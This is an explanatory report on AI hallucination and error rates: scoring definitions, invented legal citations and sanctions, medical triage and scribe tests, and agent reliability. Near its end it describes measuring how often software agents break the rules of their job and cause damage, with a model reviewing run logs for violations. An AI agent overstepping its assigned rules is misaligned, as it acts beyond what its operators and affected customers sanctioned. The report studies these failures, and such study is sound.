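Finally, the theory covers only some of the mistakes in the tests above. It classes each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, regardless of how serious a mistake is, but more than half of Saturn's failures were incomplete answers. The proof also assumes that a true statement stays true, but DeepSeek's claim about Starmer had been true when people wrote the training text. Gemini's small-boat figure came from a calculation with the wrong dates. Rewarding abstention might help with a birthday that the model never learned, but it would not help when the model has no sign that anything is wrong.

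### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

In December 2025, Google published results from FACTS, its set of factuality tests. *Google reveals that leading AI chatbots still fail 30% of the time* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%. That score doesn't show how many of the other answers were false and how many were admissions of ignorance.

The term "hallucination rate" can refer to several fractions. Suppose two hypothetical models each receive 1,000 questions. The first answers 800 correctly and 180 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. The second answers 500 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and abstains on 400.

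| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 18% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 18% | 17% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 20% |

The first model has the higher accuracy and, by the last definition, a hallucination rate of 90%, which means that when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. The third row shows a different figure, the share of all the answers a model gives that are false, and on that measure the two models are almost equal.

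Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the first model scores 800 − 540 = 260 and the second scores 500 − 300 = 200. With a penalty of 9 points, they score −820 and −400, so the more cautious second model scores higher. A model that never answered would score zero and beat both, because both answer too many questions on which they are less than 90% likely to be right.

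### What web search repairs and what it adds

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. This helps with facts that are missing from the training text or have changed since, such as who is prime minister. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they note that when a search finds no clear answer, the usual scoring still favours a guess.

Search can also introduce errors. Gemini's small-boat answer used a total that was only three days old, so the total almost certainly came from a search. The model had current figures but combined them wrongly.

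A search may also find pages that are false. Full Fact (2026) described an earlier trial in which it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published fact checks on them. It counted 39 major errors. Some answers improved once a fact check was online, while others cited fake news pages as sources. Search is probably weakest when a false claim is new, because pages repeating the claim usually appear before any that correct it. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested their models through the developer interface, which may behave differently from the public apps.

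In Forum AI's test, 35% of the answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. ChatGPT did so in 51% of its answers. A reader may take such a citation as independent support, although citing a state outlet is not always an error, for instance when the question is about a government's position.

Language affects the choice of sources too. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on current news from six regional BBC services, five of which publish in languages other than English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. A chatbot may therefore answer a question about a local event from a foreign summary, which may contain different figures. The chatbots also did worse in Hindi.

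A citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Forum AI says that the answers that looked most professional and best cited were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. That finding relies on the company's AI grader, but human markers in the EBU and BBC study found significant sourcing issues in 31% of news answers. At worst, the cited source does not exist, as when lawyers have cited AI-invented cases in court.

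Google also places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results, so people read them without choosing to ask a chatbot. In the test by Which?, these summaries scored 61% for accuracy, compared with 67% for Google's Gemini chatbot and 58% for ChatGPT. The test had 15 questions about personal finance, far too few to give an error rate for search summaries in general. In separate research by Which?, an AI Overview included the misleading claim that consumers could leave any contract without a penalty.

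## Court filings that cite cases that do not exist

A lawyer's written argument to a court, called a brief, relies on earlier decisions. The citation for each decision gives the name of the case and where to find it. A language model that has learned what citations look like can write a convincing one for a case that never existed.

The first widely known example was Mata v. Avianca, an injury lawsuit in New York against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of court decisions about such filings, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline challenged these citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

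He also attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then added the fake opinion's full text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it a few days later.

### One brief, from drafting to sanction

In June 2025, the defence lawyer in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in the same New York court, filed a brief asking the judge to dismiss the case. The brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a summary of the two 2026 rulings on the matter by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives enough detail to trace how the false citations ended up in the filing.

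The lawyer had the first chance to catch the false citations. By his own account, he found cases through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review, and never checked the citations himself. If that is accurate, the AI review may have added some of the invented cases. Checking a few citations by hand would probably have revealed the problem. With 14 false citations among 60, looking up five at random gives a 75% chance of finding at least one, and looking up ten gives a 95% chance.

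Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that other lawyers uncovered the problem. The court then ordered the defence lawyer to explain why it should not punish him. His response, which also appeared to be AI-generated, contained another false citation. The judge warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. Despite this warning, he filed a further brief citing another case that did not exist.

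In February 2026, Judge Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a decision on the merits. In October, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In the February ruling, the judge objected to the lawyer's refusal to verify what he filed, not to the use of AI for legal research.

Larger firms with formal checks can make the same mistake. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable law firms in the world, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case that misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed several authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). The lawyers did not follow the firm's policy of verifying anything AI had generated.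 Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review before filing also missed the errors.

The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge on 18 April and submitted a three-page list of them. It also rechecked its other filings in the case. Press reports from that month mention no sanction.

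### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law students in Paris about AI, started his database in April 2025. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material generated by AI, usually a fake citation. An allegation by the other side is normally not enough, though Charlotin includes some rulings where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

| Date | Cases in the database |
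|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| January 2026 | 719 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The latest figure comes from Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The earlier ones come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), the database, and Vaquill AI, a software vendor that recorded the October total. About two-thirds of the October cases were American, but Charlotin covers the United States better because court records there are easier to get.

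In early June, the database had 1,058 American cases. In about 60% of them, the person responsible was representing themselves, and in the rest it was a lawyer. At about the same time, Lexis had flagged 889 decisions that mention suspected AI fabrications and Westlaw had flagged 797, so the count for even one country depends on who compiles it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British barrister's list, reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

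New cases seem to be getting rarer, though the recent figures are probably incomplete. The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third, and 117 from the fourth up to 23 November. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions were cases from before the fourth quarter. The third-quarter figure may therefore still rise.

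These numbers can't be converted into an error rate because no court systematically records how many filings people wrote with AI. If the 376 cases from the third quarter came from 50,000 such filings, courts caught false material in about 0.75% of them, or about 0.04% if they came from a million. Either figure would leave out errors that no one noticed.

Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The UNC Law Library's article calls it chilling that the only visible cases are those in which someone was caught and the judge wrote about it. The data are compatible with both views.

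### Rates measured in tests

Tests of the tools themselves give error rates. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point up to late 2025. They gave the models 92 requests for legal documents similar to filings that had got people into trouble, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

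The share of false citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation, if errors were independent. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. But GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and the test provides little evidence about paid models.

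Many lawyers use specialised tools that search a legal collection and write an answer from what they find. In Stanford tests from 2024, such tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested survey tools from Westlaw and Lexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law and compared them with STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped develop.

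| Tool | Correct answers | Share of existing provisions found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Random guessing would get half the questions right. Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw's reported many provisions that did not exist or did not apply, while Lexis's missed most of the real ones. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it.

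The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled over months, had gaps, and correcting it raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not make this correction for the commercial tools, whose true scores may also be higher. The questions were about statutes, so the results don't measure how often the tools invent cases.

The most recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tested eight systems on European data protection law and a French-language national civil code. Researchers had assembled the systems from older models. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On data protection, one GPT-5 system made about 18 claims per answer, so 20% of its answers contained an unsupported claim even though only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported.

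The study's stricter measure raises a doubt about these figures. It counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, so it should never be higher than the broader measure. But for the same GPT-5 system on the civil code, the stricter measure is 16.6% and the broader one is 8.3%. The two measures apparently come from different judgements of the same answers.

### Three mistakes with different checking costs

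Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* breaks down 3,609 errors in court cases, using an analysis by the company LawDistrict. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5, running as an agent with access to legal databases and web search, look for them.

| Mistake | Share of recorded errors | What a checker has to do | Share of planted errors GPT-5 found |
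|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Look up the citation | More than 80% |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | 20% | Get the opinion and search for the words | 95% |
| The case is real but does not support the claim | 26% | Read the opinion and judge what it decided | 83% |

The first mistake is the easiest to check with a complete database, but Americans without a subscription often lack access to one. The free service CourtListener has gaps, and commercial providers may charge up to $100 per query. In the test, 132 genuine citations returned no result in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 25%. Canada has a free database that covers all its jurisdictions, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

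An invented quotation takes longer to check because the checker needs the full text of the opinion. A search will then show whether the quoted words are there, unless the opinion is available only as a poor scan.

The third mistake takes the most work to check, because no search can settle it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that whether a case supports a claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. A decision can say exactly what a brief claims and still carry no weight in the court that receives the brief. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often write plausible text but cite cases that do not say what the text claims. Such errors are probably underrepresented among recorded errors, because a judge or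 opponent has to read the case to notice them.

AI checkers can help, but they also create work. GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but about 60% of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, found only 63% of the errors, and 24% of its warnings were false alarms. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. GPT-5 also needed about 15 steps per excerpt, and a typical excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

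When the person filing a document skips these checks, the cost falls on the opposing lawyers and the court.

### What courts require and whether it works

American federal courts already hold lawyers responsible for what they sign. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court went further and amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Some jurisdictions also require people to disclose their use of AI.

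The duty extends to lawyers who join late. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules through a brief with AI-generated citations. The judge fined two of them $3,000 but did not fine the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

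According to UNC Law Library, at least one judge has also cited fake cases or misrepresented real ones. A false citation in a ruling could do more harm than one in a brief, because later courts may rely on it.

There is little evidence on whether sanctions work. In one New York case, a court imposed a financial penalty in September 2025 and restricted further motions. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) reports that the same party then filed a flurry of motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, including cases that did not exist. Flycatcher's opponent also kept filing false citations after a warning. These examples show that sanctions do not stop everyone, but anyone they did deter would not appear in the records.

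Sanctions are also a poor fit for people without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases. They have no law licence to lose, and courts have noted that many don't know AI can invent cases. Liu and colleagues recommend clear guidance for them and free access to all case law.

Charlotin attributes the apparent decline in 2026 largely to better models and tools rather than to deterrence. False citations rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which counts against a steady improvement, though models may have improved since then. A fair test of Florida's rule would check random samples of filings from before and after the change, both in Florida and in a state without such a rule.

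The kind of error may also be changing. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now extend beyond invented material. If newer tools invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of entries in the database will fall faster than the number of errors.

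## Medical triage, advice and clinical notes

In AI medical advice, the most common serious mistake is leaving out something the patient needs. Omissions are harder to catch than false citations, which anyone can look up. A doctor could check every sentence of an answer without noticing that it never mentions a test the patient needs.

### Advice to clinicians

Family doctors often send specialists written questions about their patients. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 such questions from Stanford's health system, with details changed to keep the patients anonymous. The cases cover ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology.

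For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. They listed 4,249 actions in total, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. The ratings determine what counts as a mistake and how serious it is.

| Rating | What the advice should do | Potential harm if it does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend the action | Severe |
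| 8 | Recommend the action | Moderate |
| 7 | Recommend the action | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Either | None |
| 3 | Leave it out | Mild |
| 2 | Leave it out | Moderate |
| 1 | Leave it out | Severe |

Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

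In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the next infusion and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead with a slower infusion and use other drugs to prevent a second reaction. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

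The study's mid-2026 version tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

Doing nothing for any of the patients would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models. Doing nothing can only produce errors of omission, so only about 37% of the cases contained an action that all three physicians considered critical. A model that missed such an action in 20% of all cases would have missed one in more than half of the cases that contained one.

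These percentages are based on the assumption that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing, so they are not rates of injury. An AI grader compared each answer with the list of actions and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, although the grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. A doctor had wanted a specialist's help with each case, so the cases are weak evidence about routine visits.

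The benchmark also includes 1,000 variants of the cases, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the variants, but the drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general models.

### Doctors who used the advice

Wu and colleagues then tested whether AI helps doctors with the same cases. In a randomised study, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six patients. For two patients they could use only conventional resources such as web searches and reference works, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

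The physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than the leading models did alone. In cases where they used the GPT-5.4 window, they sent it only 1.8 messages on average and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Adding every recommendation the model had made, good or bad, would have produced plans that outscored both the physicians and the model, so the two made partly different mistakes.

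The scoring rewarded completeness, so a physician who wrote a short plan lost points for leaving out steps they might have taken anyway. The study compared written plans and did not follow any patients.

### Emergencies rated too low

Members of the public usually have no specialist's list to check an answer against. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They logged the underlying model as GPT-5 mini with reasoning, and users could not choose another.

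Each prompt described a patient and asked for one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The main test had 30 scenarios, each written both with and without test results and vital signs. Each version had 16 variations, for a total of 960 answers.

The most widely quoted result is that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). All of those answers came from two scenarios. The researchers also tested four classic emergencies, which they reported separately.

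| Emergency | Answers that rated it too low |
|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke | 0 of 32 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 32 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 32 |
| Aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery | 0 of 32 |

Over all six scenarios, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Both this figure and the 52% depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the service misses emergencies in real use. The 32 answers about asthma also provide much less information than answers about 32 different patients would.

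The asthma result is still alarming. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and the test results, in the version that included them, pointed to impending respiratory failure. Several answers cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis scenario, one answer correctly named the condition but gave the same recommendation. Similarly, the models that failed SaliTrap, the benchmark of impossible requests, often pointed out a problem and then ignored it.

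ChatGPT Health also made the opposite mistake, recommending a doctor in 65% of cases where the right answer was to stay at home. It overrated the urgency of 34% of these cases when it was given test results, and 95% when it was not. But test results did not always help, since all five answers that underrated the urgency of ketoacidosis came from the version that included them.

### What changed the recommendations

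The 16 variations changed the patient's race and gender, whether they had trouble getting care, and whether the prompt included an "anchoring" statement, in which a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The researchers looked for effects in two groups of scenarios.

None of the four changes had a reliable effect in scenarios where the single right answer was prompt or emergency care. The recommended care was not urgent enough in 13% of answers with an anchoring statement and 18% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. There were too few errors to rule out an effect from the other three changes.

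Anchoring did matter in edge cases, where either of two neighbouring recommendations was acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers (13%) with an anchoring statement and in 8 of 240 (3%) without one. The paper's odds ratio of 11.7 makes this increase sound larger. It compares odds within the same scenario and has a 95% interval of 3.7 to 36.6. Many of the shifts may have been harmless, since 99.5% of all answers in the edge cases between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency" stayed within the acceptable range.

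ChatGPT Health can display a crisis message to users who mention suicide, but whether the message appeared did not track the level of risk. In one scenario, the user had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained no test results and in none of the 16 when it did. In another scenario, where the user had not identified a method, it appeared in all 16 answers with test results and in 7 of 16 without them.

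The test's format may have made the chatbot perform worse. The prompts required it to use only the information provided and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Asking whether the asthma patient was getting worse might have changed its recommendation.

Medical tools don't all err in the same direction. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined a tool for physicians and reached the conclusion in their title, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. But a tool can be too cautious. One that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency, but it would be useless for triage.

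### A headline about half of all answers

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* covers a 2026 BMJ Open audit, another widely reported study whose result needs even more careful interpretation. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI ten questions in each of five categories: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were "problematic".

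The headline suggests that a person with an ordinary medical question today has an even chance of getting a bad answer. The audit does not support that, for three reasons:

- The researchers asked the questions in February 2025, so the answers come from much older models than those people were using when the results appeared.
- Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice, in areas where misinformation is common. The 49.6% is therefore not an everyday error rate.
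- "Problematic" covers a range. About 30% of the answers were "somewhat" problematic, which leaves about 20% that were "highly" problematic.

The title of BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, includes the two grades, but the CIDRAP headline omits them. The audit does show that in early 2025, people who asked leading questions about cancer or vaccines could easily get bad advice. The finding matters because some people do ask such questions, but a newer audit would be needed to show whether it still holds.

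### Lay people with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared written tests with real use. A written test gives the model all the relevant facts at once, whereas in real use patients have to decide which symptoms to mention and then what to do with the reply.

Researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and to choose the right kind of care. They randomly assigned some participants a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

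| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could identify nearly all the conditions, but most of that knowledge did not appear in the participants' answers.

Information was lost in both directions. Participants often described only some of the symptoms, so the chatbot was working from an incomplete case. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but they also suggested wrong ones, and participants frequently did not pick out the right one. Even moderate losses at each step add up. If a model identifies 95% of conditions from a full description, users describe 70% of cases well enough, and they adopt half of the correct suggestions,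 the overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 33%. (The last two figures are invented.)

The physicians in the NOHARM study also failed to use much of the AI's advice, but it still improved their plans. They knew which details mattered and could judge the suggestions. A lay person who can't do either needs the chatbot to ask the right questions and make the most important part of its answer stand out.

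All three models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Higher scores on medical exam questions would not show that they do, because the models in the trial already did well when tested alone. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji writes that the decisive test for such tools is real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

### Notes from recorded consultations

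An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from British and American research collections, and none involved a real patient.

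AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for mistakes and proposed 5,898 that seemed important enough to review. Two other model reviewers (one used the same model as the search) then tried to refute each one, with a third settling disagreements. The 618 findings that survived were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3%. The mistakes included the following:

- The doctor says on the telephone that they can't examine the patient, but the note describes a physical examination.
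- A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. The note records an aspirin allergy, which could lead another doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
- The doctor proposes a thumb splint, immediately changes it to a wrist brace, and the note says that the splint was applied.
- The doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice and no diagnosis.
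- A patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

In a clinic, a scribe with access to the patient's record would often have the patient's name and the date. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with a mistake falls to 24.8%.

### How the reviewer's instructions set the error rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the error rate depended on the review by having the same possible mistakes in 115 of the notes judged under different standards. The strict standard was to reject a finding if there was any defensible way to do so. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

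| Reviewer | Notes with at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| First model, strict | 27.8% |
| Second model, strict | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient | 96.5% |

The notes were identical in all four rows, and changing only the first model's instruction raised the rate from 27.8% to 96.5%.

The strict figure is probably too low, because the two clinicians who reviewed the findings judged all 13 of the rejected ones they saw to be genuine mistakes. Of the confirmed mistakes, a physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Clinicians may instead tend to agree with any supposed mistake someone points out to them.

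The standard also affects which kinds of mistake appear common. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed mistakes here, but 54% to 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers. Reviewers can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but they have to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. The strict panel confirmed 32% of proposed errors in doses and measurements and only 6% of proposed omissions.

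### Scribes in practice

Doctors who rated notes from their own visits found problems about as often as the strict panel did. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians who volunteered to use an AI scribe rated 356 of its draft notes and had concerns about 32% of them. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found a mistake that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected, such as wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes.

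The physicians could count only the mistakes they noticed, usually a few hours after the visit. Of the 960 notes with data on editing, they left 143 (14.9%) unchanged, so those drafts went into patients' records as the AI wrote them. This does not show that the physicians missed anything, since most of the rated notes had raised no concerns.

Notes written by people also contain mistakes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In another comparison, blinded raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes were consistently worse, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. A busy doctor may still prefer a mediocre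 draft to writing the whole note after hours, but the draft saves time only if checking it carefully takes less time than writing the note.

Buyers have not always given accuracy much weight. Ontario's procurement agency played two simulated consultations to scribes from competing vendors and had medical professionals assess the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes what they found in the notes from the 20 vendors that won approval:

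- Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information or treatment steps, such as a referral for therapy.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

The test exposed mistakes by all 20 vendors, although two recordings are far too few to estimate any one vendor's error rate. The agency still approved the vendors. Accuracy counted for 4% of the maximum score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still qualify. Vendors also produced the notes without evaluators watching, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

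The auditor recommended a minimum accuracy score and software that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations. A confirmation button would record who was responsible for a note, but a doctor could click it without reading the note.

### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

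AI can also check a clinician's work. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, first tried automatic reminders based on fixed decision trees, but these could not handle the variety of patients its clinicians saw. It then introduced AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to review the clinician's entries during a visit and warn of possible mistakes, while the clinician still made every decision.

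Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision-support tool, across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians looked for errors in the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 100 in 1,000 visits would have involved a diagnostic error without the tool, about 84 would with it.

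The study took place in working clinics, which is a great advantage, but it has important limits. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, took part in the research. The reviewers judged written records, so a tool that prompted clinicians to write more complete notes could have made their care look better than it was. Patients' own reports of recovery showed no clear difference between the groups. Penda had also spent years developing decision support and designed the tool to avoid overwhelming clinicians with warnings. A clinic that simply gave its staff a chatbot might not get the same result.

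In the later NOHARM trial, American physicians also did better with AI than without it, which supports the main finding. The trial used a newer model and random assignment, but it scored written plans for test cases instead of care for patients.

### How a tool that makes mistakes can reduce errors

A checking tool can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the clinician, as long as it leads the clinician to correct more errors than it introduces. Suppose clinicians make an error in 100 of 1,000 visits. The tool detects 60 of these errors, and the clinicians correct 40 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 50 of the 900 visits without an error, and in 10 of these, the clinicians replace a good decision with a bad one.

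| | Visits with an error |
|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100 |
| Corrected after a warning | −40 |
| Introduced by a false alarm | +10 |
| With the tool | 70 |

In this invented example, the tool misses an error in 40 visits and raises a false alarm in 50, so it is wrong in 90. It still reduces the number of errors by 30%, because clinicians ignore most of the false alarms and the missed errors would have happened anyway.

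The benefit disappears if the clinicians become less careful. If they relied on the tool and made errors in 160 visits before any warning, the same rates of correction and false alarms would leave about 105 errors, more than with no tool. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement should correct it, could also lead them to follow more false alarms.

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the person or system it checks. In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues had models review medical advice before the grader scored it. This generally worked better when the reviewer came from a different company than when a model reviewed its own answer. But adding a reviewer did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

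## Software agents that act inconsistently or do damage

In the Kenyan clinics, the software only gave warnings, and a clinician made every decision. An agent that works without such a person changes bookings, files or databases itself, so a mistake takes effect at once. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, examined how dependably agents do such work. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 and borrowed their criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures can kill people:

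- Consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way.
- Robustness: whether performance holds up when the wording of a request, the format of the data or the condition of the tools changes.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks the rules of its job, and how serious the consequences are.

The agents worked on two kinds of task. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. A program then compares the airline's database with the correct final state, so an agent that books the wrong flight fails even if its replies were polite.

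The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated tool failures, and with changed data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

### Scoring consistency

If p is the share of runs of one task that succeed, the consistency score for that task is

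(2p − 1)²

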